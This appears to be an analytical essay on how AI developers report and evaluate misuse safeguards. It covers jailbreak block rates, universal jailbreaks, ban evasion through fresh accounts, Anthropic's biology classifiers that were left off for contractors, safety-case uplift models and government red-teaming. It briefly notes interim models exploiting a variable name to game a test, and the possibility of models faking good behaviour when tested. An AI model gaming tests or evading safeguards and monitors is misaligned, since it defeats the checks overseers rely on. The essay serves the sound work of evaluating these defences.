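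The card also discloses a flaw in a test that OpenAI is retiring. The model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from groups of five candidates. OpenAI did not tell it how many were correct, but some interim versions worked out from a variable name in the test software that there was only one. Astra scored zero on this test, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Publishing an embarrassing flaw like this gives readers some reason to believe the rest of a developer's report, but also reason to wonder whether other tests have flaws that nobody has noticed.

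### Disclosed, asserted and withheld

The card explains the design of the safeguards in some detail. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on dangerous biology, and a slower reasoning model then blocks any response it judges to fall into a forbidden category. OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. It trains the model's refusals separately from these monitors so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. This is a sensible way to try to make the layers independent, but showing that it worked would require a count of the attacks that got past both the refusals and the monitors.

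OpenAI describes its account enforcement only in general terms. Staff may review accounts that reach certain risk levels, and can restrict, suspend or ban them. The company says these thresholds vary between products and will change, but doesn't say how many suspicious requests an account can typically make before anyone acts.

The central claim is that the safeguards are sufficient for release. The supporting reasoning is in an internal Safeguards Report, and the card contains only a public summary because OpenAI considers some of the detail useful to attackers. OpenAI also withholds three scenarios it used to test the safeguards, each involving a particular pathogen and attacker. It showed these to selected third parties, which is better than full secrecy, but readers still have to take the company's word for how the safeguards performed. In its announcement about preparing Astra for release,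 OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To dispute that, an outsider would first need to know how much risk OpenAI considers sufficiently small.

Anthropic instead spreads its case over system cards for individual models and a periodic risk report, and the cards rely on one another. For example, Anthropic says it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Claude Opus 5. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic treats the CB-1 threshold as reached but not the next one, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, and describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. A reader who wants to know why Anthropic thinks its models fall short of CB-2 therefore has to consult the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. In that card, Anthropic calls the decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

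| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known weapons | High threshold treated as reached | CB-1 threshold treated as reached |
| Help with novel weapons | Critical threshold not reached, on four design tests | CB-2 threshold not reached, on a less clear judgement than before |
| Failures of safeguards described | Jailbreaks found in testing, which drew out help with cyberattacks | Biology classifiers switched off for contractors for eleven months |
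| Material kept back | Internal Safeguards Report and three attack scenarios | Redacted passages, including one whole incident |
| Final decision | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal committee | Anthropic, whose Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask for outside review |

The rows on novel weapons are the most useful to compare. OpenAI gives scores and marks, so outsiders can argue about whether the marks are right. An admission that the judgement has become difficult is less precise, but it shows that the developer is no longer very sure, which a table of failed tests can obscure.

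### What a block rate leaves out

Reports on safeguards often contain a percentage of harmful requests that the system refused or blocked. Suppose a developer reports that it blocks 99%. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through at a block rate *b* is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - b^{\,n}$$

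For 100 attempts at a 99% block rate this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Block rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts are not independent, which can help or hurt the attacker. Someone who sends the same blocked request 100 times learns little more than someone who sends it once, but a skilled attacker studies each refusal and changes the wording. If this leads to a universal jailbreak, which works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned, the block rate for that person falls to almost zero while the published average hardly changes.

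Two groups of attackers can face the same block rate but differ greatly in how many of them succeed. In one hypothetical case, every attempt has a 1% chance of success, whoever makes it. In another, 99 out of 100 attackers never succeed, and the last one has a universal jailbreak that always works. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, the block rate is 99% in both cases. After 100 attempts each, however, 63% of the attackers in the first case have at least one harmful answer, compared with 1% in the second, so the second looks far safer.

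OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This argument is good if harmful answers get through at random, but much weaker if an attacker has a jailbreak that keeps working. Suppose that a weapon takes at least five harmful answers and that each attacker makes 100 attempts. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, only about 0.3% of attackers get five or more answers. If instead 1% of attackers have a jailbreak that works every time, that 1% get all 100.

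Monitoring and bans also change an attacker's chance of success. If the developer bans an account at its tenth blocked request, an attacker in the first case has about a 10% chance of getting an answer before the ban, instead of 63%. With ten fresh accounts, the chance is back to 63%, so how much bans help depends on how hard it is to return under another name. Bans triggered by blocked requests do nothing in the second case, because the system never blocks the attacker who gets through. To catch that person, the developer has to look for harmful material in the conversations it allowed. This sometimes works for biology. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report lists biological misuse among the kinds of activity the company disrupted over the previous months.

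The percentage also depends heavily on which requests the tester chose. The Astra card contains several rates for biology.

| Requests | What the tester tested | Safe or refused |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's severe biology prompts | Model alone | 99.8% |
| OpenAI's dual-use biology prompts | Model alone | 97.0% |
| Jailbreaks for severe biology, written to beat earlier models | Model alone | 98.2% |
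| Requests that SecureBio thought the system should refuse | Model with safeguards | 82.9% |

The lowest figure comes from SecureBio, the only outside tester in the table, although the model it tested had more protection. SecureBio may have a different standard from OpenAI for what should be blocked, and some of the answers that got through may have been fairly harmless. Still, the first and last rows would give very different impressions if read alone.

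The jailbreak results can exaggerate Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused only 10.3% of the same prompts. OpenAI used attacking programs that it had told to defeat earlier models rather than Astra, and it warns that the older models' low scores are to be expected. It reduced this problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in Astra's training. Even so, Astra's score of 98.2% will probably fall as people develop attacks on it.

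A flagship model's block rate is also weak evidence of how well safeguards work on the cheaper models sold beside it. OpenAI later added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the card and treated both as High in biology. Sol refused 81.3% of the same severe-biology jailbreaks, and Luna refused 73.0%. These figures exclude the production classifiers. The smaller models may also give an attacker less useful help, but an attacker can choose whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to jailbreak.

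OpenAI used a better measure in another experiment, in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. The model succeeded only if it gave no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This is the right way to score a defence against a persistent attacker, though OpenAI tested the model without its outer safeguards. The company also reports that one part of its automated red-teaming used about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. That figure shows effort, but it would be more useful to the public to know how much skilled work it takes to find a universal jailbreak in the complete system, and how long the jailbreak lasts before the developer notices.

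### Classifiers that were not running

All of these tests assume that the safeguards are switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that they had been off for some users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biology classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers.

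The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging of suspicious traffic, so the monitoring that should have exposed the failure was missing too. Once Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

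Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The search supports this, but people read only the transcripts that Sonnet 5 picked out, so the number of dangerous ones it missed is unknown. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

The gap already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first risk report and rated the risk as very low. The company now says it did not consider the feedback platforms in that report, and it has revised its rating of the risk at that time to low. This could have happened without any dishonesty. The February report would have read the same whether or not the classifiers were running on the contractors' traffic, so it gave readers no evidence on that point.

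The August report is better evidence of the company's honesty, since Anthropic could have fixed the fault without disclosing it. Anthropic says it published the report partly so that other developers would check for the same fault. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have no such faults, may not have looked for them, or may have found them and not disclosed them.

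### How developers redact

Anthropic has explained in several documents why it withheld text. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it withheld passages that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The ASL-3 report of May 2025 also left out preliminary analyses that staff were still refining.

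Developers' reasons for redacting safety reports deserve different amounts of deference. A working jailbreak is dangerous to publish, whoever publishes it. Commercial secrecy protects the company, which also decides how much public benefit would justify disclosure. Analysis withheld because it is unfinished may contain the doubts about a safeguard. If developers labelled each redaction with its reason, readers could at least see how much of the missing text was withheld because it was dangerous and how much because it was inconvenient to the developer.

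Readers can also find it hard to judge how much a report leaves out. The table of contents in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists an appendix with a redacted title, between one on the company's levels of protection and one on the security of its models' weights. In August, Anthropic withheld an entire incident. It had given an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction. The review described the incident as among the most informative about the model's alignment and concluded that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but kept the redaction.

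A model is a strange choice to review its own developer's report, and the model acknowledged this conflict of interest at the start of its review. But it had access that no member of the public has, and Anthropic published criticism of itself that it could have left out.

People outside a company can also read the full text. For the pilot report, Anthropic showed all the redacted passages to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered one section of the February 2026 report and drew on a version with five passages that the public could not see. That section was about AI doing research on AI, so the review gives no evidence that redactions in the biology sections were appropriate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an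 external review of the August report but did not. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

### Late and missing reports

A safety report can help people decide whether to trust a model only if it is available when they start using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

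Developers have some reason not to publish a full report on every minor update, because testing takes time and the work would occupy staff who could be testing the models that matter. But members of the public could use the "experimental" Gemini, and attackers can misuse a model whatever the developer calls the release. The developer also decides whether a model counts as frontier, so exempting a model because it isn't frontier is safe only if somebody has already tested it enough to know that it adds no serious risk. Publishing a short note with those results would take very little work.

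OpenAI published the Astra card on launch day and has since kept a dated list of changes to it, including corrected scores on a health test. Risk reports can lag behind events. Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July, and thezvi remarked that a month's delay, which would have seemed fine a year earlier, now felt long. But the report also discussed an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. System cards tied to a launch can omit such models, even though employees and contractors may be using them.

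### When developers change their own rules

Developers can rewrite their own frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, with a substantially new version. Anthropic said the old policy had succeeded in some ways, such as pushing it to develop better classifiers for chemical and biological content to meet the ASL-3 standard, but that other parts had not gone as it hoped. AINews reports that Anthropic had continued to find it difficult to tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

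The most controversial change was to Anthropic's pledge, in the old policy, to stop developing more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful ones continue, and could leave them ahead. Anthropic also argues that some safeguards are difficult for a company to achieve alone.

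Critics can reply that the pledge was meant to resist competitive pressure. Outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that the company can drop when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. But under a strict pledge, crossing a threshold could halt the company's work, which gives its staff a strong motive to find that the model hasn't crossed it. A weaker consequence may lead staff to assess the model's capabilities more honestly, but it also reduces the assessment's effect on what the company does.

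Anthropic has also reworded the threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic says that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. On a natural reading of the old threshold, the models might well have met it.

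There may be a good reason for the new wording, since "significantly help" is vague enough to cover an ordinary search engine and nobody could apply it consistently. But a reader who sees only "threshold not reached" in two successive reports would think that nothing was different, when the model had become more capable and the threshold had changed. When OpenAI retired two biology evaluations, it reported Astra's results on them one last time, next to the results on the new ones. A developer that changes a threshold could likewise give its verdict under both the old and new wording for at least one report.

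The promises are also getting harder to track. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments lists a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which also covers chemical and biological threats. Anyone who wants to hold the company to a commitment now has to check which document contains it and which version was in force when the model was released.

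## Arguing from test results to a level of risk

The conclusions in these reports go beyond the test results. Suppose a good test finds that people hired to break a model's safeguards need 40 hours to find a working jailbreak. That result does not settle whether the developer should release the model. Forty hours of work would deter someone who was merely curious but barely delay someone willing to spend a year on a weapon, and it would no longer protect anyone once someone who succeeded posted the method online.

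NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project outline from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, distinguishes what an evaluation tests from what its findings can establish. An evaluation may examine a bare model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, or the effect of AI access on what people can do. A high score on a virology test is evidence about the model and a high block rate is evidence about the safeguards, but estimating expected harm from either also requires assumptions about who the attackers are and what they will do.

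A safety case sets those premises out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, until each is small enough for someone to test or for a specialist to judge, and attaches evidence to each. An outsider who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that fails, which is impossible with a bare statement that the safeguards are sufficient.

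### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in February 2025. The document describes a procedure that ends with an argument from test results to a level of risk.

The developer first states what its safeguards have to achieve, and can start from its own usage policy. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The institute also wants the developer to name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it is making. These additions matter because no safeguard prevents every misuse by everyone, and the developer can never strictly meet or clearly fail a requirement that doesn't specify an attacker or a level of risk.

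The next step is a plan of the safeguards, which the institute sorts by what they do. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people with access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards prevent such people from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attackers learn. The plan leaves out protection against theft of the model, and the developer may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the people involved.

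In the third step, the developer gathers evidence, which can include red-teaming of the whole system or of single parts, tests on fixed sets of requests, and automated attacks. The institute recommends that third parties either collect some of this evidence or assess the developer's. In the fourth step, the developer plans how to test again after release, since new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it. The institute sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and in publishing a version, redacted if necessary.

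*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template of concrete questions that follow the steps, which the institute's abstract calls "lightweight". A developer that answered them would have a written record of its requirement, the attackers it assumed, its safeguards, its evidence, its schedule for retesting and its reasons for thinking all this is enough.

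The order of the steps is useful because a developer that writes down its requirement before testing will find it harder to relax that requirement when the results disappoint. But the principles do not specify how strict the requirement should be, and a company with poor safeguards could complete all five steps by using a weak red team. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. One of its recommendations is that developers report on each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers.

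### Inability and control

A developer can argue in two main ways that its model is safe from misuse. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes inability arguments, that the model could not give seriously harmful help even if it tried, from control arguments, that the system cannot do so given the safeguards around it. Google DeepMind has used both for misuse. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) placed total inability first among four kinds of argument for the safety of advanced AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments for the systems of the time and would need arguments about safeguards once models became significantly more dangerous.

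The two arguments can fail for different reasons. An inability argument fails if the tests underestimated the model, for instance because better prompting or a little extra training brings out an ability that the testers missed. If it is sound, it holds for every user and on every platform, even if the model's weights are stolen or published, at least until someone trains the missing ability in. A control argument can fail even if the developer understood the model perfectly, because someone finds a new jailbreak or an engineer changes a setting. It also applies only where the safeguards run.

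Developers now need both control and inability arguments. OpenAI's case for Astra relies on control for known weapons and on inability for highly dangerous new ones. If the inability argument is wrong, safeguards designed to stop novices may be the only protection against misuse by a trained scientist.

### How the example safety case measures effort

The most detailed public model of a control argument is hypothetical. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose assistant could meaningfully help with some large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with them, expected harm stays below a threshold *T*. It divides this into three claims:

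- The assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route.
- While the safeguards are in place and staff follow certain procedures, the risk from that route stays below *T*.
- The safeguards will in fact stay in place.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The first claim is an inability argument, and the rest of the case depends on it. If the model can also help trained people, or help novices by a different route, the conclusion could be false even if every later claim is correct.

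Most of the effort goes into supporting the second claim. Specialists write a set of harmful requests covering the stages of the route, and keep it from the staff who design the safeguards so that those staff cannot tune the system to it. A red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests. Its members can take the requests in any order, reword them or split them up, and use any method available to a novice, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would have given. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent getting past the safeguards.

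Bans need to be tested separately, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. To determine how big the penalty should be, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks on new accounts. Testers can't use the illegal methods a criminal would try, so experts have to estimate how much those would help.

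This procedure answers several complaints about block rates in published safety reports. It measures the effort of people who adapt to each refusal, and it tests the layers together. It also shows when someone finds a universal jailbreak, because the curve suddenly climbs.

### From effort to expected harm

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses the next stage, the uplift model, to link these measurements to a decision about release. The model is based on the idea that safeguards slow attackers down, and that some attackers will give up before they succeed.

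Let *a* be the expected number of attempts a year and *D* the expected damage if one succeeds. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks on the project. The function *f*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) describes how long attackers are prepared to work, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who works for time *t* succeeds. The expected harm per year is then

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

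The developer works this out with the success curve for a world without the assistant, and again with the curve for the assistant and its safeguards. The uplift is the difference:

$$U = R_{\text{safeguarded}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

(In the paper, the formula for the world without the assistant contains the curve for the unprotected assistant. This appears to be a slip, since the definitions supply a separate curve for that case.)

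Red-teaming provides the curve for the safeguarded assistant. Suppose a novice with the unprotected model would make *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r/Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E(r)* days, then

$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The attacker makes the same progress as before, only later. Taken literally, this means very strong safeguards could reduce an attacker's chances of success below what they would be without AI. A sensible attacker would stop using the model at that point, so uplift should never fall below zero.

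### A worked example

Clymer and colleagues leave the main inputs to specialists, so every input below is invented and the results do not estimate any real risk. In this example, there are 10 attempts a year, and a success causes 10,000 deaths on average. A novice would make two requests a day, and the red team takes half a day to get each one past the safeguards. The safeguards therefore double the time needed to make any given amount of progress. The chance of success grows with the square of the months spent. After one month, that chance is 0.001% without AI and 0.01% with the unprotected model.

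| Attacker gives up after | Share of attempts | Chance without AI | Chance with unprotected model | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.0025% |
| 4 months | 25% | 0.016% | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 12 months | 5% | 0.144% | 1.44% | 0.36% |

The average chance of success without AI, weighted by the share of attempts, is 0.0119%. Multiplying this by 10 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success gives 11.9 expected deaths a year. The same calculation gives 119 for the model without safeguards and about 29.8 with them. The uplift is therefore about 107 deaths a year without safeguards and about 18 with them. If the developer had set its threshold at 25 extra deaths a year, it could release the model with the safeguards on.

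The 5% of attackers assumed to persist for a year account for about 60% of the risk, but nobody knows how long such people would really continue. The next table varies only that length of time.

| The most persistent 5% give up after | Deaths a year without AI | Deaths a year with safeguarded AI | Uplift | Below 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.5 | 16.3 | 9.8 | Yes |
| 12 months | 11.9 | 29.8 | 17.9 | Yes |
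| 18 months | 20.9 | 52.3 | 31.4 | No |
| 24 months | 33.5 | 83.8 | 50.3 | No |

The safeguards and the red team's results are the same in every row, so no amount of extra testing would help the developer determine which row it is in. Past attacks are also too rare for the developer to infer this from them.

The outcome also depends on how an attacker's chances of success grow with time. If they grew in proportion to time rather than to its square, extending the longest attempts from 12 to 24 months would raise the uplift by only about a quarter, instead of nearly tripling it. The Active Site trial measured novices over eight weeks, so it provides little evidence of how the chances grow around 12 months.

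Average evasion time can mislead, just as an average block rate can. Suppose half the attackers have a jailbreak that takes no time to use, and the other half need a full day per request. The average is still half a day, but the uplift in the original example would rise from about 18 deaths a year to about 54, because the attackers with the jailbreak gain more than the others lose. The paper therefore treats evasion time as a distribution, and a developer that published only the red team's average would leave out the most important part of the result.

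The uplift model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes, so the number of attempts is the same with and without it. This seems doubtful, since an assistant that will answer endless questions could lead people to try who would otherwise have thought the project hopeless. If it doubled the attempts in the original example from 10 to 20, the uplift would be about 48. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but say that developers can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error should exaggerate the risk. To make this one conservative, a developer would have to add the extra attempts explicitly.

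### Keeping the estimate current

The risk estimate is valid only while the red team's results still describe the live system. Once a model is public, far more people look for jailbreaks than any company could hire, and those who find one may share it with someone more dangerous. The hypothetical developer therefore follows three policies. It refuses to release an assistant whose estimated risk is above the threshold. It continues red-teaming after release, letting testers work for months and buy jailbreaks as a criminal would. If it forecasts that risk will exceed the threshold, it fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

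Clymer and colleagues tested whether a one-month response is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times. When the jailbreak appears, those partway through an attempt continue from where they are, but now progress as fast as they would with the unprotected model. Risk rises gradually because each attempt takes a long time. With the paper's example settings, risk crossed the threshold about three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response would come in time.

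Both numbers are illustrative, and the paper describes the month as arbitrary. The three months start when the jailbreak appears and the one month starts when the developer notices a problem, so the developer has about two months to notice. Developers will often find publicly posted jailbreaks sooner than that, but a careful attacker has a strong reason to keep one private.

The faulty setting that left Anthropic's biology classifiers off for its contractors for eleven months would have used up this margin several times over. It also exposes a weakness in the safety case's third claim, that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence for this claim is that the developer has committed to its procedures and that no outsider seems both willing and able to remove the safeguards. This does not cover accidents by the developer's own staff. A real safety case would need evidence that the classifiers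 were running on every platform, and an alarm that did not depend on the same setting as the classifiers.

The approach suits some threats better than others. Clymer and colleagues mostly consider harms that take days or weeks of interaction with the model, and they leave faster ones as an open problem. If a single jailbreak could let someone cause mass harm in a few days, a one-month grace period would be useless. Threats with many routes to harm are also difficult, because specialists struggle to write a set of requests that represents them all. A biological attack that needs months of laboratory work is a relatively good fit, at least if the attacker is a novice.

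### Objections

A result such as 17.9 deaths a year is open to the criticism of false precision, because it looks like a measurement but comes mostly from guesswork. Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Developers have to decide about release anyway, and without a model they make the same guesses without showing them to anyone. Developers can also choose pessimistic inputs, though Clymer and colleagues warn that too many of these will lead to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

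The reply is stronger for some uses of the model than for others. In the worked example, the safeguards remove five-sixths of the added risk in every row of the second table, but the amount that remains varies fivefold. A developer can therefore use such a model with some confidence to compare two sets of safeguards or to decide which unknown to study next. But a safety case has to show that the remaining risk is below a fixed threshold, and the model's estimate of that risk is less reliable. Publishing the range of estimates over plausible inputs would be more honest than publishing one number, even if the range includes the threshold.

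Another difficulty is that nobody knows who the attackers are. The paper's safety case requires red team members to be more competent *on average* than individual novices, which may be too weak. The danger comes mainly from unusual people, and a very large public includes some who are better at jailbreaking than anyone a company employs. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by adding a public bounty program, open to talented strangers, and by letting testers use whatever others have posted. Those measures would still miss a capable attacker who works alone and tells no one. The calculation also doesn't cover people with scientific training, so a developer would need a separate case for them.

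The third objection is that the developer writes the safety case. It chooses the specialists, the inputs and the threshold, and earns money if the case succeeds. The paper addresses this conflict of interest for the red team. Testers get large bonuses for breaking the safeguards and hold no shares in the company, and the developer drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues. The paper has no comparable protection for the specialists who choose the inputs. "Expert assessment" is the only evidence listed for the claims that the test requests are representative and that the uplift model's inputs and the worst-case simulation are conservative. As the second table above shows, a developer with inadequate safeguards could reach the answer it wanted by assuming that the most determined attackers give up after a year, and it might sincerely believe this.

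Defenders can answer that a written case makes such a choice visible, so critics can attack it. Critics can also rerun the calculations, since an interactive version of the uplift model is public. This is a good answer only if the developer publishes its inputs, or at least shows them to an auditor or another reviewer with no stake in the release. It would also help to set the inputs and the threshold before the red team reports its results, because nobody would yet know which assumptions were convenient.

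The case also claims that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which has become harder to take for granted since 2025. Clymer and colleagues supported this claim partly by saying that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer writing a case for a 2026 model would need new evidence. OpenAI's recent training guidelines include tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

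### What developers have published

Probably no developer has published a full misuse safety case of this kind. Anthropic's ASL-3 report of May 2025 is probably the closest, but it argued that the safeguards met Anthropic's own standard rather than making a claim about how much harm to expect. OpenAI has kept its equivalent for Astra internal. One reason for the lack of published cases may be that the method is immature. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that it needed more research before anyone could establish best practices. Another likely reason is that a complete case contains information hazards.

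OpenAI has recently begun to use the term "safety case", mostly for a problem other than misuse. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

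The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. According to the Indian Express, they include cleaning training data so that models do not earn rewards for cheating, attacking the company's own sandboxes (the sealed environments where models run) to find gaps, keeping uneditable records of what models did, and using monitoring that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI states that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company.

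These are precautions against what a model might do on its own. They would not measure how long a malicious user would need to get help with a pathogen from the finished product. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the proposal would be enough even for its own purpose, but thought full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of present practice.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases among other new processes. It also said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. At each stage, staff evaluate whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. An argument about misuse would belong at the public stage. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and a committee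 of its foundation's board "may" review these decisions, but it does not commit to a review of each one.

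## Tests of safeguards by outsiders

The bodies allowed to review OpenAI's release decisions belong to OpenAI or its foundation. Outsiders also attack the company's safeguards, with or without an invitation.

The testers with the best access work for governments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own red team, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work inside NIST, the federal standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards. Developers also bring in specialist organisations, such as SecureBio for biology, and pay bounties to individuals who find jailbreaks. Unaffiliated researchers test the public product from ordinary accounts.

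OpenAI and Anthropic work with the two government bodies voluntarily, so either company could stop. Most Americans seem to want review to be compulsory. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 65% preferred compulsory government review of advanced models before release and 22% preferred voluntary review.

### One engagement from start to finish

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI tested the biology safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The work began in May 2025 and continued through their releases in July and August.

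OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could examine the others separately, and stopped its enforcement system from banning them. Real attackers have none of these advantages, and OpenAI points out that AISI found some failures that would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. But a small team with a few months needs some help to make up for having less time than attackers.

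Most of this matches what the institute had asked for in October 2024. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asked for a version of the model without refusal training, control over the other safeguards, access to fine-tuning, regular technical discussions with the developer, and enough time for testing. It estimated that light automated tests take a few days and that full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. It also asked for guarantees that developers would not log AISI's tests, because a developer that has seen the questions could train its model to pass them. OpenAI's account does not mention fine-tuning or logging. To protect developers' information, AISI gives each company and each pre-release exercise a code name, and only staff on a named list can see the material.

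Teams from AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining its classifiers, and AISI then attacked the new version.

The public learned the outcome in September 2025, from a few sentences in OpenAI's post. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. AISI was apparently still finding universal jailbreaks at that point. The reassurance therefore depends on the bans, which the exercise did not test because OpenAI had turned them off for the testers.

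UK AISI published its own post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, but it contains no figures and refers readers to the companies' accounts. NIST did the same on behalf of CAISI. OpenAI does not say whether it fixed every weakness or how many hours AISI spent testing, so the main public verdict is AISI's opinion as worded by OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar engagement, in which Anthropic gave both organisations several versions of its classifiers and the scores the classifiers assigned to each attempted attack. At critical times the teams were in daily contact. The testers found universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single fault. The restructuring suggests that Anthropic wanted more from the tests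 than a favourable sentence for its system card.

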